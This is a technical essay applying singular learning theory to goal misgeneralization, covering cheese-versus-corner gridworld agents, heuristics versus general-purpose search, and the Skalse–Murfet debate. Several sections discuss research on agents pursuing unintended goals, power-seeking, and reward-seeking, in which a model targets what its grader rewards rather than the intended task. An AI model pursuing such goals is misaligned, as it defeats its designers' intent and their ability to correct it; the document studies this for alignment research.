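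Suppose one weight $x$ matters only when the cheese is in the corner, and another weight $y$ only when it is elsewhere. Suppose also that, with both weights measured from their values at each policy, the extra regret grows like $x^2 + y^4$ around the corner policy and like $x^2 + y^2$ around the cheese policy. For positive $\alpha$, the learning coefficient is 3/4 for the corner policy and 1 for the cheese policy, so the corner policy is simpler. At $\alpha = 0$ the terms in $y$ disappear and both coefficients are 1/2, so the corner policy is no longer simpler.

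Real networks use the same weights in both kinds of episode, so some advantage might remain. A mouse that seeks cheese has to locate it even when it is in the corner, which could constrain more weights than always heading up and left. This makes a higher $\lambda$ plausible, but confirming it would take a measurement at $\alpha = 0$.

Elliott and colleagues came close to such a measurement. They took agents trained at positive values of $\alpha$ and re-estimated their LLC using only episodes with the cheese in the corner. The move from phase 2 to phase 3 often appeared as a spike or a sudden change of slope in the estimates, although both policies have zero regret in those episodes. This suggests that a change of goal can show up in the geometry even when it doesn't affect the reward. But these estimates varied far more, both within and between runs, than those at the original $\alpha$, and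 they don't establish which policy has the lower $\lambda$.

Agents trained at $\alpha = 0$ learn to head for the corner. A lower $\lambda$ or the order of learning could explain this. If an agent first learns to move up or left and then to take the shortest path to the corner, it reaches zero regret without needing to look for the cheese.

In the follow-up, starting weights appear to break a tie between directions. At $\alpha = 1$ the cheese is equally likely to be anywhere, so reward favors no direction. Yet at step 2,000, 79 percent of 101 agents had one or two directions with distinctly lower susceptibilities. Elliott and colleagues also found these directions harder to disrupt when they altered the network's internal activity, so the difference affected how the agents computed their moves. The directions that stood out varied from run to run and depended mostly on the starting weights.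 Mirror-image versions of a network should be about equally degenerate, so $\lambda$ can't explain the choice between them.

### How many levels prevent the wrong goal

Instead of predicting how a tie will break, a designer can try to remove it by adding levels in which the goals require different behavior. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how many such levels it takes. They used three environments with walled mazes:

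- In Cheese in the Corner, the unintended goal is to reach the corner.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the unintended goal is to reach the dish on which the cheese usually lies.
- In Keys and Chests, the mouse needs keys to open chests, and the unintended goal is to collect more keys than it can use.

With ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, agents pursued the wrong goal in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests unless at least about 10 percent of the levels distinguished the two goals. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1 percent was enough, and much longer training slightly lowered the share needed.

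The free energy formula suggests a lower threshold, at least in the open grid of Elliott and colleagues, where the corner policy's extra regret is about $0.62\alpha$. With $\Delta\lambda = 202.5$ and a million episodes, the posterior would put more probability on the cheese policy than on the corner policy once $\alpha$ exceeded about 0.45 percent. The mazes and the training algorithm differ, so this is not a direct test of the formula. But in both environments, training appears to require more evidence against the corner policy than the posterior would.

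Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested methods that choose training levels on which the agent has high regret. A mouse that ignores cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so these methods select such levels more often. In terms of free energy, this raises the training regret of the corner policy. They prove that if a policy is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret, its expected return in deployment is within $\epsilon$ of the best achievable for any mix of the levels available to the adversary.

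The methods find such policies only some of the time. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them prevented the wrong goal when 1 percent of the levels distinguished the goals. The strongest combination edited existing levels to make new ones and was given the exact best return for each level. It was robust in all three environments at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. When the same method estimated the best return from past episodes instead, it did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. High returns were rare in the levels that distinguished the goals, so the method underestimated how far the agent's return fell below the best possible.

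Choosing among the existing training levels can't help if none of them distinguishes the goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that a method that edits levels could still prevent the wrong goal, provided its edits could create levels that distinguish the goals. The designer must then be able to build such levels and reward the mouse correctly in them.

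## Whether degeneracy favors general-purpose optimizers or collections of heuristics

The mouse in the gridworld has one task and can do it well with a few simple rules. An agent that trains on many tasks could succeed in two ways. It could learn a separate heuristic for each task, a rule that gives a good action in one kind of situation without comparing alternatives. Or it could become a general-purpose optimizer, which has a description of success for each task and uses one search procedure to compare possible actions.

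The difference matters for goal misgeneralization because an agent with a search procedure can stay competent in unfamiliar situations, so if its goal description is wrong, it could pursue the wrong goal skillfully. A collection of heuristics is more likely to simply fail in those situations.

### What each design costs

Suppose there are $K$ tasks and each heuristic adds $\lambda_h$ to the learning coefficient. The search procedure adds $\lambda_s$ once, plus $\lambda_p$ for each goal description. By the sum rule for $\lambda$, the totals are $K\lambda_h$ for heuristics and $\lambda_s + K\lambda_p$ for search. If both designs fit the data equally well and $\lambda_h$ exceeds $\lambda_p$, search has the lower total when

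$$K > \frac{\lambda_s}{\lambda_h - \lambda_p}.$$

As an illustration with invented values, let $\lambda_h = 10$, $\lambda_s = 400$ and $\lambda_p = 2$. The threshold is then 50 tasks.

| Tasks | Total $\lambda$ for heuristics | Total $\lambda$ for search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 420 |
| 50 | 500 | 500 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 800 |

With 200 tasks and a million training examples, the posterior would favor search even if its average loss were up to about 0.017 higher. But the threshold depends heavily on the assumed values. If heuristics share features, so that each adds only 3, search is favored only above 400 tasks. If a single goal description serves every task, 41 tasks are enough.

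The sum rule is exact for heuristics that use separate weights for separate tasks. It is only a rough guide for search, because the search procedure affects the loss on every task. The loss therefore curves more steeply in the search procedure's weights than in those of a heuristic, which affects only one task. This steeper curvature affects the constant-order terms of the free energy.

Suppose the tasks are equally common and each weight has the same effect on the tasks that use it. Then only $n/K$ of the $n$ examples depend on a given heuristic's weights, so each heuristic has a complexity penalty of $\lambda_h\log(n/K)$, while the search procedure has a penalty of $\lambda_s\log n$. With a million examples, this raises the threshold from 50 tasks to about 73.

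Rare situations work in favor of search. By the free energy formula, a heuristic is worth learning only if it lowers the average loss by more than

$$\frac{\lambda_h\log n}{n}.$$

With $\lambda_h = 10$ and a million examples, this is about 0.00014. If the heuristic lowers the loss by 1 each time it applies, the situation must occur in at least 139 examples, or about one in 7,200. For rarer situations, the posterior would favor having no dedicated heuristic, and behavior would depend on the other heuristics. An agent that already has a search procedure needs only a new goal description, whose reduction in loss outweighs its added complexity after 28 examples. If an existing description covers the case, the agent needs nothing new.

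More data makes more heuristics worth learning, which raises the number of tasks in the comparison. A Bayesian learner could therefore start with a few heuristics for common situations and switch to search once enough rare situations matter.

### Reuse and program length

The argument that degeneracy favors search is that one search routine can be reused across many tasks. A programmer who needs plans for 200 tasks can write one planning routine and call it 200 times, which takes much less code than writing 200 separate routines. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry discuss why functions with short programs might also fill more of a network's parameter space.

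Lucius starts from Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every possible program and gives shorter ones exponentially more weight. Among programs of a given length, exponentially more implement a hypothesis that fixes fewer bits, because the remaining bits can take any value. Lucius suggests that something similar holds for a network's weights, though he calls this account oversimplified.

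The link between program length and $\lambda$ is looser than the story implies. Murfet cites a theorem about noisy Turing machines, a variant of the standard mathematical model of a computer, in which $\lambda$ is in a certain sense a lower bound on program length. He thinks the same is true of neural networks, and that $\lambda$ is not a good approximation of program length. If he is right, the shortness of a search program would limit its $\lambda$, but a long list of heuristics could also have a low $\lambda$. Lau and colleagues constructed an extreme case, a random lookup table with $\lambda = 1/16$.

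Networks also resemble circuits more than programs. A comment on the discussion by Lucius and colleagues points out that a function can have a short program without having a small circuit, because the program can run for a long time. In a search, for example, a program can repeat one comparison step thousands of times, but a network that passes its input once through a stack of layers needs separate weights for each repetition. If the 400 in the count covered only one step, ten steps would need 4,000, and the threshold would rise to 500 tasks. A language model can avoid some of this duplication by writing out its reasoning, since it reuses the same weights for each new word.

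Dmitry mainly objects that what SGD can find matters more than what the prior favors. His example is parity, where the network has to determine whether an odd number of bits in a hidden subset are on. No single bit gives any information about the answer, so the gradient barely indicates which bits belong to the subset, even though linear algebra can identify them easily. According to Dmitry, SGD provably can't learn the most efficient solution. SGD needs a path of small improvements from typical starting weights to the final algorithm. Lucius agrees with him.

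This objection makes search look less likely than the count does. A heuristic for one common task is useful as soon as it works, but a partly built search procedure may be useless. Training could therefore keep adding heuristics long after search would have dominated the posterior.

Kaarel describes a possible endpoint of such training, based on work on how networks learn group operations such as modular addition. In this picture, the network adds up the outputs of many small circuits, each only somewhat better than chance. If 1,001 independent circuits each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 55 percent of the time, their majority vote is right about 99.9 percent of the time. Kaarel expects real circuits to depend on one another, because training would select circuits that compensate for each other's errors. A network like this could be very accurate without containing anything like a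 single general procedure.

### Parts that can vary independently

Dmitry thinks trained networks are modular because of the limits on what SGD can find. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues propose that degeneracy itself favors modularity. Suppose each of two modules in a network has free directions, along which its weights can change without affecting its output. If the modules don't interact, moving along a free direction in one leaves the other's free directions intact, so their degrees of freedom add up.

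If an internal value from one module feeds into the other, some of this freedom may disappear. Bushnaq and colleagues can then guarantee independence only for changes that leave the shared value unchanged. They estimate how many degrees of freedom a connection of strength $w$ removes at a loss tolerance $\epsilon$:

$$\gamma = \left(1 - 2\,\frac{\log w}{\log \epsilon}\right)\tilde\gamma,$$

where $\tilde\gamma$ is the number that a connection of strength 1 would remove. At $\epsilon = 0.0001$, a connection of strength 0.1 removes half as many, and one of strength 0.01 removes none.

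Separate heuristics fit this description well, since each can have its own weights and doesn't need to exchange information with the others. A shared search procedure sends information to the parts of the network that handle each task. But search could itself be a fairly isolated module that takes in a goal and returns an action. The argument therefore favors narrow connections between parts more clearly than it favors heuristics over search.

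Bushnaq and colleagues hold the weights that connect the modules fixed. Letting those weights vary could add further degeneracy that they have not calculated, so they claim only that modularity lowers $\lambda$ if everything else is equal.

Another of their results may be more direct evidence that degeneracy favors heuristics. If several ReLU neurons in a layer are active on exactly the same training inputs, the network can mix their weights in many ways without changing its output on those inputs. Under suitable conditions, a block of $s$ such neurons has about $s^2$ free directions, so one block of 100 neurons has about 10,000, while ten blocks of 10 have about 1,000 in total. Neurons that serve a single heuristic might all be active only in one type of situation, which would make them highly degenerate. A search procedure has to compare options, which probably requires neurons that are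 active on different inputs and so have fewer free directions.

In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared networks built from independent parts with networks that spread each part of the computation over many neurons. In their main test of the theory, a network received three on-or-off signals and had to draw the corresponding combination of three striped patterns. They counted a network as compositional if its first-layer neurons mostly responded to one signal each. At every network size they tested, the compositional solutions were flatter, as measured by the sum of the curvatures.

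This supports the idea that independent parts make a network less sensitive to changes in its weights, although the sum of the curvatures is not $\lambda$. But Do and colleagues also argue that compositional solutions fill a shrinking share of the low-loss volume as networks get wider. For $P$ parts, $L$ layers and $W$ neurons per layer, their proof bounds the share by

$$\frac{W!}{(W-P)!\;W^{PL}}.$$

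With three parts and two layers, the bound falls from 0.26 percent at a width of 6 to about 0.0004 percent at a width of 60. So each compositional solution could have a relatively large region while the other solutions together fill far more space.

The proof of the bound assumes that every alternative arrangement has at least as much volume as a compositional one, which is part of what a comparison of volumes should establish. Do and colleagues also say that compositional solutions fill nearly all the low-loss volume at the ideal width and depth, but their bound for that size is 0.26 percent. Their experiment doesn't settle the matter, because it measured how often training found compositional solutions, not their volume. That frequency was highest at a width of 6 and fell as the networks got wider.

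### Circuits that repair themselves

Redundancy could also favor a collection of overlapping mechanisms. When researchers disable one component of a network, others sometimes compensate, an effect called self-repair. Murfet conjectures that solutions with self-repair have lower free energy than otherwise equivalent ones without it. He reasons that self-repair makes behavior robust to small changes in the weights, which implies a lower local learning coefficient and therefore more posterior probability. He describes this as an intuition, untested when he wrote.

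A two-weight example illustrates how the conjecture could work. Let $a$ and $b$ be the errors in two components, either of which can perform the whole task alone. The excess loss is $a^2b^2$, because the network fails only if both components are wrong. If the network uses only the first component, the loss is $a^2$. Both cases have $\lambda = 1/2$, but the redundant second component raises the multiplicity from 1 to 2. With a million examples, this lowers the free energy by about 2.6 and multiplies the posterior odds by about 14. If the network instead needs both components, the loss is $a^2+b^2$ and $\lambda$ rises to 1.

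In this example, a backup has a modest advantage and no drawback. A real backup may need extra weights to detect when the main component has failed, which could cancel the advantage. The first step of Murfet's argument is also uncertain, because disabling a component is a large change and $\lambda$ depends on small changes. If the conjecture holds, degeneracy would favor heuristics that overlap enough to back one another up. A single search procedure would have no such backup unless the network also learned a copy of it or kept some of its heuristics.

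None of this work compares the $\lambda$ of a learned search procedure with that of heuristics that do the same tasks. Elliott and colleagues estimated the LLC for each phase of the gridworld agents. The agents that reach the cheese from anywhere had the highest estimates, but they need not be searching, because a mouse can find a shortest path across an open grid by comparing its position with that of the cheese. Do and colleagues measured curvature, and the argument of Bushnaq and colleagues is theoretical. The values of 10, 400 and 2 in the count are therefore guesses.

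A direct measurement would need a problem that one architecture can solve in both ways, such as mazes that a network can either plan through or cross with memorized turns. Researchers would train networks on different numbers of mazes, identify which method each network uses, and estimate the LLC of both kinds of network on the same mazes. The count predicts that the LLC of the memorizing networks would rise faster with the number of mazes and eventually exceed that of the planning networks.

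### Power-seeking and varied environments

Elliott and colleagues suggest that the number of training environments could also affect whether an agent seeks power. With many environments, the optimal policy recognizes each one and acts to suit it. But acquiring resources or control may be useful in most of them, and a single policy of doing so may be simpler to represent than many tailored policies. The posterior could then give more weight to the power-seeking policy even if it earns somewhat less reward.

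Suppose, again with invented numbers, that tailored policies for 200 environments have a total $\lambda$ of 2,000 and a resource-gathering policy has a $\lambda$ of 500. After a million episodes, the posterior would favor the resource-gathering policy if its average regret exceeded that of the tailored policies by less than about 0.021. After ten million, that limit would fall to about 0.0024. With enough training, the posterior would therefore stop favoring the resource-gathering policy unless it earned at least as much reward as the tailored ones.

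Elliott and colleagues suggest this as a possibility but did not test it. One weakness is that resources earn reward only if the agent uses them for the task, so a successful policy would still need some knowledge of each environment. Their argument also doesn't depend on the agent using search. In the Keys and Chests mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, agents learned to collect more keys than they could use, and a simple heuristic like "pick up any key" would produce that behavior.

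Training dynamics give a separate reason to expect general strategies. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a quantitative framework for describing which training pressures make a model's traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers verified it in experiments with different training setups and models. Variety in the training environments could be one such pressure, if it favors strategies that work in all of them, such as reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that.

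A simple calculation, separate from the framework, shows why variety in training environments could matter. Suppose training makes 1,000 updates spread evenly over 50 environments, and each update raises the odds of any strategy that helped by 1 percent. A heuristic that helps in only one environment gets 20 of these increases, which multiply its odds by about 1.2. A strategy that helps in every environment gets all 1,000, which multiply its odds by about 21,000. The general strategy can therefore start out thousands of times rarer and still become dominant. With only one environment, both strategies would gain equally, and the general one would stay rarer.

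*Physics of RL*, a post about a mathematical toy model, proposes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, reward-seeking can dominate after training even if it was very unlikely beforehand, provided the training is diverse enough. The boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes, so each tenfold drop in the initial probability multiplies the diversity required by about the same factor.

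Evidence that reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking is mixed. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning and used synthetic documents to teach them the preferences of their grader and of another authority, such as users or the law. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. These comparisons test whether training produces reward-seeking, not whether more varied training produces more of it.

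In both the Bayesian and the dynamical accounts, training in many environments favors general strategies, but the accounts differ on the role of the starting point. The initial network matters only through the prior in the Bayesian account, whereas in the dynamical account a strategy grows from its frequency at the start of reinforcement learning. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning copies of a model to make a general strategy more or less common, then giving each copy the same varied training. If the final frequency depended strongly on the initial one, $\lambda$ alone would not be enough to predict the outcome.

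### Generality and human values

Even if training favors general-purpose optimizers, researchers disagree about whether that moves an agent's goals toward human values or away from them. Some worry that a more general agent will find more harmful ways to pursue an imperfect goal. For example, an agent whose goal is to increase the value of a stock portfolio might work out that starting a war would help. Others worry more about agents that are not general enough. These agents may have partly memorized how to behave well in familiar situations and could behave very badly elsewhere. One reply is that this is a lack of capability, which should shrink as systems improve.

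A third position is that a preference for simple or general solutions has essentially no effect on whether an agent's goals match human values. The count partly supports this. The search procedure contributes the same $\lambda_s$ whatever goal it serves, so a preference for search doesn't by itself favor any particular goal.

The complexity of the goal description, $\lambda_p$, can still make a large difference. If two goals fit the training data equally well and one has a $\lambda_p$ lower by 2, the posterior odds in its favor grow like $n^2$, which is a factor of $10^{12}$ at a million examples. Human values seem complicated, so a crude substitute might have a lower $\lambda_p$. But a network that has learned to predict human writing may already represent human values, and directing a search procedure at that representation might take few additional weights.

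Even if every training run with a given setup produced the same goal, designers would still need to know which setup leads to a goal they want.

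## Why complexity on the training data may leave other behavior undetermined

Suppose an agent scores each cell of a maze and walks to the cell with the highest score. The score has two adjustable weights,

$$\text{score} = w_1\cdot\text{cheese} + w_2\cdot\text{corner},$$

where "cheese" is 1 if the cell contains the cheese and 0 otherwise, and "corner" is 1 for the top-left corner and 0 elsewhere. Training teaches the agent to give a score of 1 to the rewarded cell and 0 to the rest. If every training maze has its cheese in the corner, the rewarded cell scores $w_1+w_2$ and every other cell scores 0, so the loss is

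$$L(w_1,w_2) = (w_1+w_2-1)^2.$$

The loss is zero everywhere on the line $w_1+w_2=1$. The line includes pure cheese-seeking, $(1,0)$; pure corner-seeking, $(0,1)$; and an agent that wants cheese and dislikes corners, $(3,-2)$. At every point on the line, the loss is flat in one direction and curves upward in the other, so $\lambda = 1/2$.

The free energy formula therefore gives the same result for both policies, with a loss term of zero and a complexity term of $\frac{1}{2}\log n$. The curvature across the line is also constant, so the regions around the two policies are equally wide at every tolerance.

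More data would break the tie if the two policies had different learning coefficients, as the line and the point did in the earlier example. The estimates of $\lambda$ also differed between the two bracket-matching rules. But the odds between the cheese and corner policies stay the same however many training mazes are added.

### What decides between the two policies

For a Bayesian learner, the prior determines how much of the posterior goes to each kind of agent. If both weights have the same Gaussian prior centered at zero, half of the posterior goes to agents with $w_1 > w_2$, which choose the cheese when it is away from the corner. If the prior standard deviation is 0.5 for $w_1$ and 1 for $w_2$, about three quarters of the posterior goes to corner-seekers.

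Under gradient descent, the starting weights determine which goal the agent learns to seek. Both weights receive the same gradient at every step, so the difference $w_1-w_2$ never changes. An agent that starts at $(0.3, 0.1)$ ends at $(0.6, 0.4)$ and seeks cheese, while one that starts at $(0.1, 0.3)$ seeks the corner.

The optimizer's path also affects where training ends. If both weights start at zero and the optimizer moves $w_2$ nine times as fast as $w_1$, training ends at $(0.1, 0.9)$. Marking the corner with a 3 instead of a 1 has a similar effect, because the corner then contributes 0.9 of the final score. This fits the theorem on linear policies that Levine describes, in which the outcome depends on how the designer encodes the input. None of these changes affects $\lambda$.

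*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this for neural networks. If a weighted sum of the input features is constant in the training data, as "cheese minus corner" is here, the matching combination of first-layer weights has no effect on the training predictions. Under a Gaussian prior, the combination's posterior is identical to its prior. Training with weight decay sets the combination to zero, which in the maze model gives $(0.5, 0.5)$, an agent with no preference between cheese and corner. Without weight decay, the combination keeps its starting value.

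This can have large effects outside the training distribution. Izmailov and colleagues found that on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, a Bayesian average over a deep network's posterior was over 5 percentage points more accurate than a single conventionally trained network. On heavily pixelated versions of them, the average scored 44 percent and the single network 69 percent. They also changed the prior on the first layer of a smaller network for handwritten digits, giving little variance to weight combinations that the training images barely constrain. Accuracy on noisy digits rose from 32.7 to 58.3 percent.

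### Weights that matter only elsewhere

The loss that defines the learning coefficient $\lambda$ is an average over the training distribution. A weight that affects the output only on inputs outside that distribution therefore adds nothing to $\lambda$, however much it affects behavior on those inputs. Changing the data can change $\lambda$ in a singular model, whereas Urdshals and colleagues remark that the leading complexity term in a regular model is the same for every data distribution.

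The two-weight agent shows how abrupt the change can be. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the loss comes from mazes with moved cheese, where the cheese cell should score 1 and the corner cell 0:

$$L = (1-\alpha)(w_1+w_2-1)^2 + \alpha\big((w_1-1)^2 + w_2^2\big).$$

For any positive $\alpha$, the only perfect solution is $(1,0)$, and its learning coefficient is 1 instead of 1/2. The corner policy has a loss of $2\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is tiny, an estimate may not show the change. With $\alpha = 0.0001$, $n\beta = 1{,}000$ and a tether of $\gamma = 1$, the estimator described earlier would return about 0.58, close to the value for a perfect tie.

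Statistical guarantees about new inputs have the same problem. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) describes the classical approach, which reweights the training error by how much more common each input is after the shift. If moved cheese occurs in 0.1 percent of training mazes and 50 percent of later ones, those mazes become 500 times as common, and the average error can grow by at most that factor. If moved cheese never occurs in training, the factor is infinite and the guarantee gives no limit on the error. The paper instead compares how the input features vary together before and after the shift, which can give much better guarantees. That comparison also fails for the two-weight agent, because "cheese minus corner" doesn't vary in training.

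Selecting training examples can't break this tie either. Wang and Murfet shifted which bracket rule networks learned by changing the training strings, but they note that reweighting the available data can't produce every change to a network. The two-weight agent is an extreme case because every training maze gives exactly the same loss function, so all the susceptibilities are zero and reweighting the mazes changes nothing.

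Networks whose outputs agree can still differ in their internal values. *The RLCT =λ first-order term for in-distribution generalization error*, a comment from an online exchange about singular learning theory, points out that the theory doesn't specify which of the remaining weight settings express the same hypothesis, although some may generalize very differently outside the training data. The comment suggests grouping settings by their hidden representations on the training data, instead of comparing outputs on every possible input. This works for the two-weight agent because, in the rewarded cell, the two terms of the score are 1 and 0 for the cheese-seeker but 0 and 1 for the corner-seeker.

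The method is less reliable in larger networks. Two networks can store the same information in different neurons and behave identically, so different representations do not necessarily mean different goals. Conversely, a part of the network that stays inactive throughout training does not appear in these representations, but it might control what the agent does in a new situation.

### Skalse's criticism

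The two-weight agent is a small case of a broader dispute about what singular learning theory explains. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) argues that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalize. The argument has three steps:

1. How a learner generalizes depends on its inductive bias.
2. For a Bayesian learner with adjustable parameters, that bias comes from the prior over parameters and from the parameter-function map.
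3. Singular learning theory abstracts away from both, so it can't explain the bias.

The theory implies a low prediction error, but Skalse calls this a "Bayesian sleight of hand" because the result is relative to the prior built into the learner. The result is informative only if that prior suits the problems people want to solve.

His example is a learner with 15 weights that fits polynomials:

$$f(x) = \theta_1x^4 + \theta_2\theta_3x^3 + \theta_4\theta_5\theta_6x^2 + \theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10}x + \theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15}.$$

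Given the single data point $x=1$, $y=1$, the functions $1$, $x$, $x^2$, $x^3$ and $x^4$ all fit. Most people would guess the constant function. Skalse argues that $x^4$ has the lowest learning coefficient $\lambda$, because it depends on only one nonzero weight and leaves the other weights the most freedom to vary. The learner would then favor $x^4$, the least plausible of the five. He concludes that low $\lambda$ and simplicity have no necessary connection, and that one can build learners in which simpler functions have lower $\lambda$ and learners in which they don't.

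The details of the example need a correction. With only that data point, the loss is $(f(1)-1)^2$. Changing $\theta_1$ always changes $f(1)$ at the same rate, so the perfect solutions form a smooth surface and $\lambda$ is 1/2 at all five functions. The five functions therefore tie, as cheese and corner did in the earlier example with fewer weights.

If the inputs take at least five different values, they determine all five coefficients of the polynomial. Each coefficient adds 1/2 to $\lambda$, so $\lambda = 5/2$ whichever of the five functions is correct. Only the multiplicity $m$ differs, and it is 11 for $x^4$ and 7 for the constant function. At a million examples, this makes the free energy of $x^4$ lower by about 10.5. Skalse's ranking is therefore right on this wider set of inputs, but because of the multiplicity and not $\lambda$.

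His broader point still holds after the correction. If all 15 weights start at 0.1 and gradient descent fits the single data point, about 94 percent of the value at $x=1$ comes from the $x^4$ term, because its weight $\theta_1$ acts on the output directly, while every other term multiplies several small weights together. This bias comes from how the learner turns weights into functions, and $\lambda$ on the training data doesn't reveal it.

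Skalse prefers the explanation that Mingard and colleagues tested, in which simple functions take up more of a network's parameter space and SGD behaves roughly like random sampling. Singular learning theory could lead to the same conclusion if one also assumes that low-$\lambda$ regions usually contain simple functions. He thinks that assumption is probably true of neural networks, but that it makes the theory's mathematics unnecessary.

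Skalse also objects that the theory describes the limit of infinite data, where classical learning theory already guarantees good predictions for any learner that is flexible enough to fit the truth but limited in what it can fit. The puzzle is how networks do well with much less data. Skalse also disputes the claim that the most singular points come to dominate the posterior. For the loss $\min(|x|,|y|)$, the low-loss settings form a cross whose arms have constant width, whereas the arms for $a^2b^2$ widen toward the crossing. A random walk on this loss therefore spends most of its time away from the center. The loss has sharp corners, which the theory excludes but ReLU networks can have.

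### Murfet's reply

The learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures how hard it is to improve a nearly correct setting of the weights in one particular model. A model could easily make an approximation of $x^2$ easier to refine than an approximation of zero. Murfet answers in the discussion under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that $\lambda$ was never meant to measure how simple a function is in itself. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes something, is closer to what Skalse has in mind.

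He also denies that a low $\lambda$ simply means a large region, because a region's overall size affects only the constant-order terms of the free energy.

Murfet then separates two puzzles. The general one is how a model with far more parameters than it needs can generalize at all. He thinks singular learning theory comes close to solving it, apart from open questions such as the infinite-data limit and the gap between Bayesian learning and SGD. The specific one is why neural networks, among all such models, do well on the data people care about. He agrees with Skalse that the theory has no deep answer to this yet, and concedes that some popular accounts had led readers to think otherwise.

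Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objects more directly in a comment. He argues that the learning coefficient depends on the data distribution, the prior and the parameter-function map, so the theory does take the map into account. Skalse's polynomial could hardly work as an example if it didn't. Foré also cites the $\lambda/n$ formula for prediction error as a real result about generalization, though for Bayesian learners.

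Foré is right about the definition, but $\lambda$ depends on the map only through the average loss on the training distribution. Skalse at first thought that, with unlimited data, this loss landscape would determine the map on the training inputs. He later withdrew the claim because different functions can have the same loss. He kept it only for noise-free binary classification where the loss on each input is known separately, and even there it covers only inputs that occur in training.

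By the end of the exchange, Skalse and Murfet no longer disagree about the mathematics, and both expect the theory to help explain phase transitions. But to explain inductive bias, Skalse would study the parameter-function map directly, while Murfet thinks it is real progress to reduce the puzzle to why networks have low learning coefficients on natural data. Another participant defends the geometric approach by arguing that the polynomial is atypical because its products create the same symmetries at every point, whereas networks have some degeneracies only at particular solutions. Skalse accepts that networks probably differ in this way, but replies that this is a fact about how they are parametrized, so one still has to study the map.

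The dispute is mostly about how models perform on new examples from the same source as the training data. When another reader asks Skalse what he means by generalization, he says he mostly means low test error. Even fully solving both of Murfet's puzzles would not be enough to predict whether training favors the cheese policy or the corner policy, because both have perfect test scores.

### A bound for changing inputs

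In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) uses an idea from Solomonoff induction to derive a bound on prediction loss that still holds when the inputs change. Among all programs of a fixed, large length, a share of about $2^{-K}$ make the same predictions as a given short program of $K$ bits, because their remaining bits can take any value. A Bayesian learner that starts with equal weight on every program therefore has a total prediction loss at most about $K$ bits higher than the short program's, whatever the inputs.

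For a network, the volume of parameter space that matches a reference network takes the place of that share. Let $p_w(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the network with weights $w$ assigns to label $y$ on input $x$. The learner starts from a prior $\varphi$ and updates it after every example. The derivation has four steps.

1. The probabilities that the learner gives to the successive labels multiply to the probability of the whole sequence, so its total error in bits is
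$$E_n = -\log_2 \int \varphi(w)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_w(y_i\mid x_i)\,dw.$$
2. Choose a reference network $w^*$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$. Let $M_\epsilon$ be the set of all weights whose log-probabilities, in base 2, are within $\epsilon$ of the reference network's for every possible input and label.
3. Leave everything outside $M_\epsilon$ out of the integral, which can only make it smaller. Inside $M_\epsilon$, each probability is at least $2^{-\epsilon}$ times the reference network's, so the integral is at least
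$$2^{-n\epsilon}\,\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_{w^*}(y_i\mid x_i)\int_{M_\epsilon}\varphi(w)\,dw.$$
4. Take minus the logarithm:
$$E_n \;\le\; \underbrace{-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p_{w^*}(y_i\mid x_i)}_{\text{reference network's error}} \;+\; n\epsilon \;+\; C_\epsilon, \qquad C_\epsilon = -\log_2\int_{M_\epsilon}\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

The last term is the number of bits needed to locate the matching region under the prior. For example, suppose the reference network loses 2,000 bits in total on 100,000 inputs. A tolerance of 0.01 bits per input adds 1,000 bits, and locating the region adds 5,000, so the learner loses at most 8,000 bits, or 0.08 per input. The bound holds for every reference network and every tolerance, so the combination with the lowest total gives the tightest bound.

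No step in the argument uses the distribution of the inputs. The bound would still hold if the inputs came from corner mazes for a year and from moved-cheese mazes afterwards, because the networks in $M_\epsilon$ match the reference network on both. It also applies to any number of examples, whereas the free energy formula describes the limit of many examples.

The bound limits only the total error, however, and assumes that the learner keeps updating. Suppose each maze is a single choice between two directions, and the prior puts 99 percent on the corner policy and 1 percent on the cheese policy. The learner makes no errors while the cheese stays in the corner. In the first maze where the two policies disagree, it gives the correct direction a probability of 1 percent and loses 6.6 bits. That maze rules out the corner policy, so the learner makes no further errors. The total loss equals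 the 6.6 bits needed to locate the cheese policy, so the bound holds even though the learner was 99 percent sure of the wrong direction in that maze. An agent whose weights stop changing after training would keep making the same error in later mazes.

### Why matching everywhere takes more bits

Singular learning theory requires a network to match the correct answers on average over the training data. Bushnaq's bound is stricter because it requires the network to match the reference network on every input. It therefore constrains weights that have no effect in training, and a single input on which a small change in the weights has a large effect can shrink the region of allowed weights a lot.

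The two-weight agent roughly illustrates the difference, with scores in place of log-probabilities. The prior is uniform on the square where both weights lie between −2 and 2, and the tolerance is 0.01.

| Weights must match | Shape of the region | Area | Bits to locate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| in corner mazes only | strip along $w_1+w_2=1$ | 0.06 | 8.1 |
| in all mazes | small hexagon around one policy | 0.0003 | 15.7 |

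Halving the tolerance adds one bit for the strip and two for each hexagon. The strip contains both policies, while each policy has its own hexagon. The hexagons have equal areas, so the stricter requirement separates the policies without favoring either.

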